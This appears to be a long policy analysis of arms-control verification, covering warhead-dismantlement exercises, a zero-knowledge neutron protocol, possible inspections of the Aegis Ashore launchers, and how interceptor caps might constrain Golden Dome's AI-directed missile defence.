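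Britain and Norway worked on this from 2007. They swapped roles: Norway played a nuclear power, "Torland", and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. In an exercise in June 2009, Torland dismantled a mock bomb with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The two countries had jointly designed an information barrier, and each had built one from ordinary commercial parts. The inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for an identical one and take the original away to examine. Even after a measurement, they could in principle examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

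The barrier gave the right answer all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the object through every stage. But *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) also describes weaknesses. Seals peeled off painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The exercise did not include checking whether the host had tampered with the equipment it supplied. None of the tests could establish that the object had been a bomb in the first place. The two governments call this the initialization problem, and they had no solution to it.

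A similar American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 went less smoothly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The inspectors didn't expect to have to explain why they accepted or rejected equipment, but the hosts wanted an equal say because a badly run check could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts controlling, and the hosts began to doubt the inspectors' sincerity. The two countries were close allies with no real weapons at stake, so rivals would probably find it harder.

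Engineers have tried to make inspection equipment easier to trust. One American team bought commercial parts without revealing their purpose and selected among them at random, so that nobody could know which parts to rig. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) describes a detector that stores secret data on punched cards and uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, when no chip designer had any reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

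### The zero-knowledge proposal

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without an information barrier. Their paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method never records the secret measurement, so nobody has to hide it.

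The host fires neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons than light ones, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand, choosing the number so that a genuine warhead will bring the detector's total to an agreed figure. The following example uses invented numbers and an agreed total of 1,000.

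| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count that a genuine warhead adds | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Count the host loads in advance | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake with material missing in front of detector 1 | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For a genuine warhead, the inspector sees only the agreed total at every detector, the same count the detectors would show with nothing in front of them. Neutron counts vary randomly, by about 32 either way for a total of 1,000, so the fake's count of 1,150 stands out clearly.

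The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. If the host could load exactly 700 and exactly 300, only the counts from the warhead would vary, by about 17 at detector 1 and 26 at detector 2. After many inspections, the inspector could work out the picture from the difference. Loading the detectors with real neutrons avoids this because the loaded counts also vary, so every total varies by about 32.

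The host could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake, with 550 at detector 1 instead of 700. The inspector therefore asks for two sets of detectors and brings in a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. After the host has loaded both sets, the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, there is a 50% chance that each set goes with the object it was prepared for. Otherwise, detector 1 shows 1,150 for the fake and 850 for the real warhead. With fresh detectors each time, the host's chance of passing five rounds is 1 in 32.

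### Testing it with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the method at a Princeton laboratory. The detectors were tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. Inspectors can count the bubbles in photographs, and the detectors have no electronics that could be tampered with. Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium stood in for the warhead. Seven detectors were placed behind them, each with an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles.

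The genuine arrangement gave a flat result, with no more variation than chance would produce. The team then tried four fakes. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube and removing one each produced an unmistakable difference. The fourth fake, which replaced one steel cube with aluminium, gave a less certain result. A genuine object would look that uneven about 1.3% of the time. Rejecting any result with a probability below 5% would have caught this fake, but would also reject one genuine warhead in twenty on a single test. A 1% threshold would have let the fake through. Repeating the test reduces the risk of both rejecting genuine warheads and accepting fakes.

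Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose there are ten objects, only the reference is genuine, and a single test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host's best strategy is to prepare one set of detectors for the reference and nine sets for the fakes. There is a 10% chance that the reference gets the right set. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that the test misses the mismatch, so the host escapes detection 19% of the time overall. A second independent round would cut this to about 4%.

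The experiment shows that the principle works for simple objects, viewed from one angle with neutrons of one energy. It used no nuclear material, and a warhead is far more complicated than a row of cubes.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia found more basic difficulties in the 2014 proposal. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they point out that a failed test reveals secrets. If the neutron source failed to start, the inspector in the example would read 700, 300 and 500, and could subtract each from 1,000 to get the picture of the warhead. Philippe and colleagues see this leakage as a possible deterrent, because a host that cheats risks exposing its design. But an honest host runs the same risk if a warhead is slightly out of position. The Sandia group suggests shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector could see that one of them was wrong but not where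 it had been. Even then, the uneven counts might still reveal something.

The method also proves only that objects match the reference. If every container were empty, including the reference, they would all pass. Inspectors could take the reference from a deployed missile of their choice, since a country that relies on its missiles is unlikely to arm them with dummies. They would have to keep that warhead under seal between inspections, possibly for years, and the seals used in Norway failed before the exercise ended.

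The Sandia group did think the inspector's late choice was valuable in its own right. It makes cheating risky even when the inspector can't fully check the equipment, and it would work with other kinds of detector.

### Why no treaty has used these methods

Past treaties could use simpler checks because they limited missiles and bombers. Even the neutron test under the INF Treaty only had to distinguish between two known missiles. The newer methods are meant for a limit on all warheads, which the United States and Russia have never agreed to. The main reason nobody uses these methods is therefore political, but their unsolved problems make it easy for a reluctant government to say no, as Powell did in 1989.

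Rival powers can't plead ignorance of the technology as easily as they once could. Yan and Glaser report that a Chinese weapons institute completed its own instrument with an information barrier in 2011. It checks six attributes of plutonium components and resembles one that American laboratories had shown to Russian officials in 2000. In October 2014, Sandia presented the template method at a workshop of American and Chinese specialists on verifying nuclear materials (Tewell, *Template Measurement Approach*, 2014). Newer work also covers record-keeping. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes prototype warhead-tracking software that could show that a state is within its limits without disclosing sensitive details of its arsenal. Inspectors would still need a way to tell whether the objects in the records are warheads.

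### What carries over to software

Some of these methods would work better for software than for warheads. Neutron counts vary, but two copies of a program are either identical or not. A computer can compare them using a hash, a short code calculated from a file, without showing the inspector the file. As with warheads, the inspector could choose late, picking which drones to check after the host has loaded approved software onto a hundred of them.

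Warhead inspection assumes that an object stays as it was, and that assumption is the hardest part to transfer to AI. A sealed container of plutonium holds the same plutonium a month later, and nobody can copy it. The owner of an AI system can copy it before an inspection, delete the original in front of the inspectors and lose nothing. The owner can also show them an approved version and load a different one afterwards. A check would have to cover what a machine runs in use. Attestation, in which a chip signs a record of what it has run, is designed to do this.

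Attributes are also harder to choose for AI models. Nuclear weapons need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors know what to measure, but no comparable ingredient distinguishes a model that can direct a missile defence from one that can't. The measuring instrument would be harder to trust as well. The Trilateral Initiative's designers kept its software as small as possible so that both sides could check it. Testing what a large AI model can do requires running it on powerful computers with a lot of other software, and either side could have tampered with any of it.

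## Aegis Ashore: inspecting a defensive launcher that could hold offensive missiles

The United States and Russia argued for years over whether the Americans could quickly turn a missile-defence system in Europe into an offensive weapon, partly by changing its software. The system, Aegis Ashore, has one site in Romania and one in Poland. It uses a type of launcher also found on warships, where it fires cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Russia said the launchers on land could fire cruise missiles too, and the United States said they could not. In early 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, both governments said in writing that they would consider checks.

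Barack Obama announced the system in September 2009 as a defence of NATO against Iranian missiles. The Romanian site began operating on 12 May 2016, according to VOA. The Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* describes each site as having a radar, a command centre and 24 SM-3 interceptors.

### One launcher for many missiles

The launcher, called the Mk 41, is a block of vertical cells that ships carry below deck. The strongest technical case for Russia's complaint comes from an American physicist, Theodore Postol (2019), in *Russia may have violated the INF Treaty*, who explains how it works:

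1. A crane lowers a missile into a cell inside its canister. The canister for an SM-3 is the same size as the one for a Tomahawk cruise missile, about 6.7 metres long, and the two look identical from outside.
2. The canister plugs into the launcher through a 145-pin connector, which is the same for every missile. Electronics in the canister report which missile it holds.
3. The control computers run the program for that missile. Postol compares this to a laptop, which needs the right driver before it can use a new device.
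4. On command, the missile flies straight up out of its canister and turns towards its target.

The cells come in modules of eight. A destroyer can have 96 cells, while the Romanian site has 24. Tomahawks have a range of about 1,300 to 2,600 kilometres, depending on the version.

### The charge and the reply

The INF Treaty banned missiles of the Tomahawk's range on land but not at sea, so a Tomahawk that was legal on a destroyer would have been illegal at a base on the coast. In 2014, after the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, the Russian foreign ministry said that putting the Mk 41 launcher on land could itself be a "direct violation" of the treaty.

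Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, rebutted Russia's legal argument in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). The INF Treaty exempted missiles developed and tested only to intercept objects above the earth's surface, which covered the SM-3. If a state tested one launcher with a banned missile, the treaty counted every launcher of that type as tested, but the United States had not fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 on land while the treaty was in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, which is otherwise critical of American policy, agrees that Russia's legal argument fails.

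Russia's military worry would have existed whatever the treaty said, and the United States gave a technical reply. In December 2017 the State Department said the sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch Tomahawks. It added that the basing agreements with Poland and Romania recorded the sites' defensive purpose. A Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, had conceded that the system might "look a lot like the system on a cruiser", but said essential parts were missing.

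Postol calls the State Department's statement untrue. He argues that the land site uses unmodified navy components and that crews would need little more than a new program to fire offensive missiles. He is convincing about the launcher, and even Moore accepted that software changes can modify it at sea. He is less convincing about the rest of the site, because he worked from public documents and photographs, which can't show what equipment is in the command building.

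Postol also argues that the radar is too weak to track long-range Iranian warheads in time, so Russian planners had reason to wonder what the sites were for. But the system is meant for short- and intermediate-range missiles, so performing poorly against longer-range ones doesn't make it useless.

On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty lapsed, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California. The Federation of American Scientists thought engineers had simply bolted a launcher to a semi-trailer. Vladimir Putin said the test proved Russia right. "All you have to do is change the software," he said of the European sites, according to RFE/RL.

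The test showed that a Mk 41 on land can fire a Tomahawk, and that American engineers could arrange this quickly. It didn't show that the Romanian site could do it with the equipment it had. Reif and Bugos (2019) note in *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test* that the test launcher had a different configuration. The test also gave Russia a reason to worry less about the two sites. If a launcher on a trailer works, the United States has little need to hide cruise missiles at two fixed bases that Russia has already threatened to attack.

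### What could Russia check?

Russian satellites could count the launcher modules and would probably detect construction of new ones. They might catch a crane loading a canister, but they couldn't show which missile was inside, what program the computers were running or what equipment was indoors. DW's *Putin vows 'symmetric response' to US missile test* (2019) quotes Putin asking after the test, "How would we know what they will deploy in Romania and Poland". The Federation of American Scientists points out that without access, Russia had only an American promise to rely on.

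Experts told VOA that the world would notice if the United States turned the site into an offensive base. That seems right for a lasting conversion, because Romanian staff would see it and might talk about it. It seems less likely to hold if the canisters were changed in one night during a crisis.

Russia also feared the interceptors themselves, because it thought they might stop its long-range missiles. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) calls this mistaken, since an SM-3 fired from Europe is too slow to catch a Russian missile heading for the United States. Russia could measure the interceptor's top speed from a ship in international waters during an American test. The Obama administration invited it to do so in 2011, but Moscow dismissed the invitation as propaganda. The Federation of American Scientists suspects that Putin's main objection was to any missile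 defence in Europe, in which case no inspection of the launchers would have satisfied him.

### The offers of 2020 and 2022

In February 2019 Russia demanded that the United States destroy the launchers. A Romanian minister, Teodor Meleșcanu, called the demand an excuse for Russia's own missile programmes. By October 2020 Russia was asking for less. The *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation* (Putin, 2020) proposed mutual checks at the Aegis Ashore sites and at Russian bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. It also offered to keep the 9M729 out of Russia's European territory if NATO countries took matching steps.

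The Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe* explains that Russia's promise covered all of European Russia, but NATO could check it only in Kaliningrad. The 9M729 travels by road, so Russia could pass every inspection there and keep the missiles elsewhere.

In December 2021, with troops massing near Ukraine, Russia sent Washington and NATO draft agreements that would have barred NATO from admitting new members. The United States replied in confidence on 26 January 2022, and the Spanish newspaper El País soon published the reply. A Pentagon spokesman in effect confirmed that it was genuine, The Washington Times (2022) reported. On Aegis Ashore, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022) and The Independent, the terms were these:

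- The United States was prepared to discuss a "transparency mechanism" to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland.
- Russia would have to provide similar transparency at two bases for ground-launched missiles, which the United States would choose.
- Washington would consult its NATO allies, particularly Romania and Poland.

The American version partly fixed the flaw in Putin's, because Russia could no longer decide where the Americans looked. But it was only an offer to discuss and did not specify what either side would see. The Polish institute assumed the offer meant inspections.

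*The US and NATO respond to the Kremlin's demands* (Rodkiewicz, 2022) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, found "seeds of rationality in secondary matters" in the Western replies. Russia answered in writing on 17 February. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022) says it was "possible to consider" the American version of an idea it described as Russia's own. The checks could confirm that the 9M729 was absent from Russian sites, although Russia still said the missile had never broken the treaty. But Russia would discuss arms control only as part of a package that included an end to NATO's expansion. The same document denies that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. The invasion began a week later, and the two sides never negotiated the checks.

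Both governments had by then proposed much the same exchange, so something other than the difficulty of inspecting a launcher stopped them. An inspection probably wouldn't have prevented the war, since Lavrov had called such matters secondary.

The checks would probably be less useful to Russia now, because no treaty any longer forbids the United States from basing Tomahawks openly in Germany. The two countries announced plans to do so in July 2024, according to ABC News' *Russia's Putin vows 'mirror measures' in response to U.S. missiles in Germany*. A similar dispute could arise in Asia, where the United States is planning an $8 billion missile defence system for Guam that includes a land-based version of Aegis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guam Missile Defense System Receives Go-Ahead* (2025).

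### What an inspection would have shown

The Carnegie report, published the month before the American offer, explains how an inspection could work. Russian inspectors would choose an agreed number of cells and look inside. An SM-3 looks very different from a Tomahawk, so they would not need to measure anything, and the Americans could cover the equipment around the missile.

Inspectors on such a visit would be good at finding a large deployment. If all 24 cells held Tomahawks, opening one would be enough. If only four did, inspectors who opened three cells at random would have a 44% chance of finding at least one Tomahawk, and opening six would raise that to 71%.

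But the inspectors would learn only what the cells held that day, not how long a crew needed to swap the canisters, whether Tomahawks were in storage an hour's drive away, or whether the missing software was ready on a disk. Suppose inspectors came once a month on a random day, and the United States planned to load cruise missiles a week before an attack. The chance of a visit during that week would be about 23%. Monthly visits would make it hard to keep Tomahawks at the site for years, but would give little protection against loading them in a crisis.

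How much that matters depends on what the United States would gain. Twenty-four cruise missiles are few compared with the 96 cells on one destroyer, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, less monitoring is needed when the gain from cheating is small. Postol argues that the danger is greater because the same computers could control more than a hundred cells, and nuclear-armed Tomahawks so close to Russia could strike with almost no warning. But satellites could see the construction of more cells, and the United States had retired its nuclear Tomahawks by 2013, so it would first have to build new ones. Russia would be least likely to notice a swap of canisters in the existing cells, but that change is also much less dangerous than what Postol describes.

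Even a cell full of interceptors might not have fully reassured Russia because, according to the Carnegie report, Russian officials have also worried that the United States might convert the interceptors into missiles for attacking targets on land. The report suggests that the United States promise never to test them in that role, and Russia could monitor compliance from outside.

### Making a change slower or easier to see

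To cover the time between visits, Carnegie proposes the visible differences, repeat visits, cameras and notices listed in the table below. Seals and a different connector could also help.

| Measure | What Russia would learn | What the United States could still do | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed visible differences between land and ship launchers | Whether a site still looks like a defensive one | Add the missing parts shortly before using them | Some details of the launcher's design |
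| A different connector on land | That a standard Tomahawk canister won't plug in | Refit the connector or make an adapter | How the canister and launcher communicate |
| Seals on loaded cells | Whether anyone has opened a cell since the last visit | Break the seals in a crisis | How often crews replace interceptors |
| Repeat visits | What the chosen cells hold that day | Change the contents between visits | The number and type of interceptors |
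| Cameras, and 24 hours' notice of any loading | When crews change canisters | Load without notice and accept that Russia will see it | When the site is short of interceptors |

Physical changes to the launcher are attractive because firing Tomahawks from it would then require engineering work, which takes longer than a software update and is easier to notice. But the Tomahawk and SM-3 canisters have the same dimensions, so a metal block that kept out a Tomahawk would keep out an SM-3 too. A different connector avoids this problem, but the sites would then need their own stock of interceptors instead of drawing on the navy's.

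The measures work better together. Inspectors would know which cell to open if they found a broken seal. If the United States had promised notice of every loading, loading a canister without notice would be a violation, and Russia wouldn't need to know what was in it.

The cameras are the hardest measure to accept. Russia has threatened to attack these sites early in a war, and live pictures would show Russia when the cells were empty. Delaying the pictures by a few days would protect the site but remove most of the warning Russia wanted. Visits carry much less of this risk. PISM's *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands* points out that they would need the consent of Romania and Poland, but American allies accepted Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty.

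### When only the software changes

Aegis Ashore is a fairly easy case for inspection because new software alone would not have made the sites offensive. They would also have needed cruise missiles, which are several metres long and recognisable to an inspector. An agreement could therefore limit the missiles without restricting the software.

Checking the software would have been much harder. Comparing hashes could show that a site was running the same program as last month, but Russia would first need evidence that this program couldn't launch a Tomahawk. Getting that evidence might mean examining code that American warships also use. The check would also have to run continuously, since a crew can replace a program far faster than it can reload 24 cells.

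Inspecting the cells would not reveal an update that only made the same 24 interceptors more effective, as better AI battle management might.

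## Golden Dome and missile defence directed by AI

Golden Dome is the American plan for a nationwide missile defence, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have prohibited. The United States is relying on AI to connect the system's sensors and interceptors, so the system could become much more effective without any change that satellites could see. No agreement limits the number of interceptors.

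### A smaller first stage

Donald Trump ordered the programme on 27 January 2025. Until then, American policy was to shoot down the few missiles that a country such as North Korea might launch, and to deter Russia and China with nuclear weapons. Trump's order instead called for a defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) recounts that in May 2025 he spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat.

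The plan for the next two years is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would protect against a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on America's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* gives 2035 as the date for the second stage, which depends on technology that isn't ready. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska, plus shorter-range batteries and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command.

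The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a layer of interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile during the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, before it can release warheads or decoys. But satellites in low orbit are always moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the world. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that could meet Trump's order would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to fire two shots at each of ten missiles launched together, or 390 for every usable shot. Each interceptor would last about five years, so maintaining the layer for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* quotes the CBO's reasoning at length.

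The budget office puts the whole system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including $743 billion for the orbital layer. Without interceptors in orbit, the total falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). If the orbital layer's cost rose in proportion to the number of missiles it had to stop at once, the United States would spend about $74 billion more for each missile a rival added to a single salvo.

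*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. Guetlein says the budget office did not price "what we're building". He may be right, because the Pentagon has not published its design and the budget office had to invent one. But the office infers from the gap between the two estimates that the real design is more limited than the one Trump ordered, or that other budgets will pay for part of it.

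Guetlein has told Congress that he won't put the orbital interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable. Twelve companies have contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop them. On 30 November, Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* relayed a report that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the competition to write the control software after they did poorly at the first milestone. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists prototype flights from 2027, an attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030.

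Funding cuts may stop Golden Dome before it is finished. The Cato Institute, which wants the programme cancelled, reports in *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* that Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have questioned the programme's cost and the need for it, according to Adevărul's Romanian report *Why Trump's "Golden Dome" Missile Shield Risks the Fate of Reagan's "Star Wars"*. But a rival can't safely count on cancellation, because the full shield is due in nine years and a missile force takes many years to build.

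### The work given to AI

In August 2026, Guetlein said the AI's main job is to combine data from military, commercial, allied and civil sensors, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He said the battle-management software also has to choose an interceptor for each threat, direct the shot and judge whether it hit. Guetlein wants commanders to be able to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated".

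Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but think officials have been too vague about when the machine takes over and which targets it may engage on its own. Nobody would have time to approve each shot in a large attack, so someone has to decide these things in advance.

Telling warheads from decoys may be the hardest task, and the Congressional Research Service lists it as unsolved. Space has no air to slow a light object down, so a balloon can follow the same path as a warhead. Software has to find small differences in how the objects spin, cool or reflect radar. AI is good at finding such patterns, but engineers can train it only on decoys they know about or can imagine, and a rival has good reason to keep its best ones secret.

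The first two large tests, in the summer of 2026, focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that in the first test an autonomous system using directed energy found and destroyed every drone and cruise missile sent against it (Gândul, *Pentagon Successfully Completes First Test of the "Golden Dome" System*, in Romanian). This is encouraging for defence against drones, but it is weak evidence about defence against warheads in space, which fly many times faster and may come with decoys.

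The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, whom the Cato Institute cites, point out that the United States has spent around $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades and gained little from it. This record is a good reason to doubt the more optimistic promises, but it is less useful for predicting what much better software could do, since none of the earlier systems had it.

### The same interceptors with better software

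Suppose Country B has 50 warheads left after a first strike and fires them all at Country A. A has 100 interceptors and fires two at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, the chance that both miss is 25%, and an average of 12.5 warheads get through. If better software then raises the hit rate to 80%, a change B's satellites would not detect, the chance that both miss falls to 4%, and an average of 2 warheads get through.

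| Average number of B's 50 warheads that get through | 50% hit rate | 80% hit rate | Every shot hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has 100 interceptors and fires two at each warhead | 12.5 | 2 | 0 |
| A has 20 and fires two at each of 10 warheads | 42.5 | 40.4 | 40 |
| A has 20 and fires one at each of 20 warheads | 40 | 34 | 30 |

With only 20 interceptors, A can't stop more than 20 warheads, however good its software becomes. At least 40 get through if A fires its interceptors in pairs, and at least 30 if it fires them singly.

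Software can also help without making any interceptor more accurate. If A could quickly see which warheads had survived the first shot, it could fire one interceptor at each of the 50 warheads, then divide the other 50 interceptors among the survivors. With the hit rate still at 50%, about 6.6 warheads would get through instead of 12.5.

B can't measure A's hit rate, so a cautious planner will assume that a software update has raised it to 80%, even though there may have been no update. To get 12.5 warheads past 100 interceptors at that rate, B would need about 79 surviving warheads instead of 50. If a first strike would destroy nine-tenths of B's force, B would have to build about 290 extra warheads in peacetime to have those 29 extra survivors.

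A wouldn't be safe even with the better software. If an average of 2 warheads get through, the chance that none gets through is only about 13%. A sensible government would not start a nuclear war on those odds, so fears that a shield will tempt its owner to attack may be exaggerated. But B's planners can't be sure that A's leaders will be sensible, or that they will understand the odds.

These numbers depend on two assumptions that would probably be false in a real attack. The first is that shots succeed or fail independently. Suppose the software reaches 80% because it recognises four out of every five warheads and never recognises the other one. A second shot at an unrecognised warhead then misses too, and 10 warheads get through instead of 2.

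The second assumption is that there are no decoys. If each warhead has four convincing decoys beside it, A's 100 interceptors face 250 objects. Firing at 100 of them at random with an 80% hit rate would let about 34 warheads through. If new software could pick out the warheads, the number getting through would fall to 2 again. Decoys therefore weaken the shield on average, but they also make its performance depend even more on software that B can't see.

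A cap of 20 interceptors still works despite both problems, as long as each interceptor can destroy only one warhead. It would fail if A put several small interceptors on one rocket, or hit B's missiles in their first minutes of flight, when a single shot could destroy all the warheads on board.

### How China and Russia have responded

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China accused the United States of using Golden Dome to undermine their ability to retaliate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) reports. Guetlein's Senate testimony gives some grounds for the accusation. He named both countries when explaining why limited defences were no longer enough, and said he wanted America's defensive capacity to "affordably outpace an adversary's offensive capacity".

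Weapons that either country has built because of Golden Dome are harder to identify. Guetlein says China is building hundreds of solid-fuelled long-range missiles and has tested a weapon that goes into orbit before coming down, which makes it harder to detect and stop. China started work on both before 2025, and Russia began its new weapons even earlier. The budget office expects that either country's existing nuclear forces could overwhelm the office's notional system, but thinks the two countries might build more to be sure of keeping that ability.

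China and Russia also have defences of their own. Russia still has interceptors around Moscow, and since 2010 China has announced tests of interceptors against missiles in space. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity with China and Russia?* argues that the two countries "have been steadily building their own Golden Domes", but the comparison is weak because the systems it describes are air defences along their frontiers. Neither country is known to have a defence that could stop a large American attack, but in a negotiation both would have something to limit in return, and the United States would have a reason to want inspections too.

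### What an agreement could limit

| Possible limit | How a rival could check it | What checking would reveal | What better AI could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of long-range interceptors | Satellites to count silos, and monitors at factory gates | Gaps in the defence and the rate of production | Raise the hit rate, up to one warhead per interceptor |
| Interceptors in orbit | Radars and telescopes, and inspections before launch | Satellite designs, including those of private companies | Very little under a complete ban |
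| Tests against long-range missiles, or from orbit | Radars, satellites and ships watching test flights | Little that rivals don't already collect | Improve in simulations |
| Sensors | Satellites to find large radars | What the early-warning network covers | Combine ordinary sensors into a better tracking system |
| Software | Hashes, attestation or inspection of the code | How to fool the shield | Anything the agreed software allows |

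A cap on the number of interceptors is the most useful of these measures because it limits what any software can achieve. A state could break out of an agreement in minutes by changing its software, but it would gain little without more interceptors, which take time to build.

Interceptors are easy to count in silos and harder to count elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes three sites in the budget office's notional system with 60 large interceptors each, and four with 48 smaller SM-3s each. American warships also carry SM-3s, and the newest version can stop some long-range missiles. A cap that excluded ships would leave a large loophole, but including them would probably revive the navy's old objection to inspectors on board. Monitoring the factories, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants from 1988,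 would avoid most of that difficulty.

A ban on interceptors in orbit should be easier to verify than it looks, because a state would have to hide several thousand of them to gain much against missiles, and replace a fifth of them every year. If the United States needs 390 interceptors in orbit for each usable shot, a state that secretly launched 100 would usually have none within reach of a given missile base. A state could disguise a single interceptor as a communications satellite, and only an inspection before launch would be likely to expose it. Since 100 hidden interceptors could seriously damage the other side's satellites, governments might still quarrel over a few suspicious objects.

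Limits on testing would be the least intrusive option, but they would have to come soon, because a test is planned for 2029. Until then, neither the United States nor its rivals will know whether an orbital interceptor can destroy a missile in flight. Simulations can improve the software, but few commanders would rely on a weapon that had never hit a real target.

Sensors were the best thing to limit in 1972, because a national missile defence then depended on a few enormous radars. Golden Dome's designers are trying to end that dependence. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing the system for operations, describes the aim as "any sensor, best shooter", according to Defense Daily. If any of hundreds of sensors can guide any interceptor, banning a few of them achieves little. Limiting them could also be dangerous, because many are on satellites that warn of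 attack, and a government without reliable warning is more likely to launch its missiles by mistake.

Direct limits on software look the least promising. As with Aegis Ashore, comparing hashes could show that a program had not changed, but not what it could do. Knowing how the program recognises a warhead would also help a rival design a decoy that fools it. *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Guetlein has refused to discuss the design in public because of "the need to preserve this capability" from adversaries, and that he was not allowed to start briefing Congress until September 2025. Given this secrecy at home, the United States is very unlikely to show the code to Chinese inspectors.

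### Could both sides accept a cap?

The main American objection to a cap is that it would leave the country exposed to smaller powers. North Korea has missiles that can reach the United States, and its government might be harder to deter than China's. Defenders of Golden Dome add that Americans shouldn't have to depend on a rival's good sense for their survival, and that engineers need the freedom to improve a defence as threats change.

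The example's cap of 20 interceptors partly addresses this. Against ten North Korean missiles with one warhead each, 20 interceptors fired in pairs would let through an average of 2.5 warheads at a 50% hit rate and 0.4 at 80%. Better software would greatly improve the defence against North Korea, but however good the software, at least 30 of B's 50 surviving warheads would still get through. A limit on interceptor numbers could therefore leave software unrestricted, and the United States would keep much of the benefit of improving it.

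But an average of 0.4 warheads still means about a one-in-three chance that at least one lands, and North Korea could build more missiles. If it had 30 missiles and the United States wanted four interceptors for each, the cap would have to be 120. That is more than enough to worry a country with 50 surviving warheads. A cap can satisfy both sides only while the smaller power's arsenal is well below what the larger one would have left after a first strike. China's expansion widens that gap, so it may make a cap easier to agree on.

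The first stage of Golden Dome would fit under a cap fairly well. Short-range interceptors around Washington could protect the president from a surprise attack without protecting the rest of the country, and the 1972 treaty allowed each side to defend its capital for much the same reason. The orbital layer would not fit under a cap, but the head of the Space Force, General Chance Saltzman, has justified it by saying that adversaries "have already put interceptors in space". A spokesperson later told TWZ that he meant weapons such as anti-satellite missiles and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. Those weapons are a good reason to protect American satellites, but they aren't evidence that either rival has missile interceptors in orbit.

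American domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle than verification. Russia spent years asking for "legally-binding guarantees" that American defences would not be aimed at its nuclear forces, and never got them. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it stated that the treaty did not restrict missile defence. Such guarantees would have been nearly impossible to verify. A cap on missile defences would be much easier to verify, but the United States would have to give up more.

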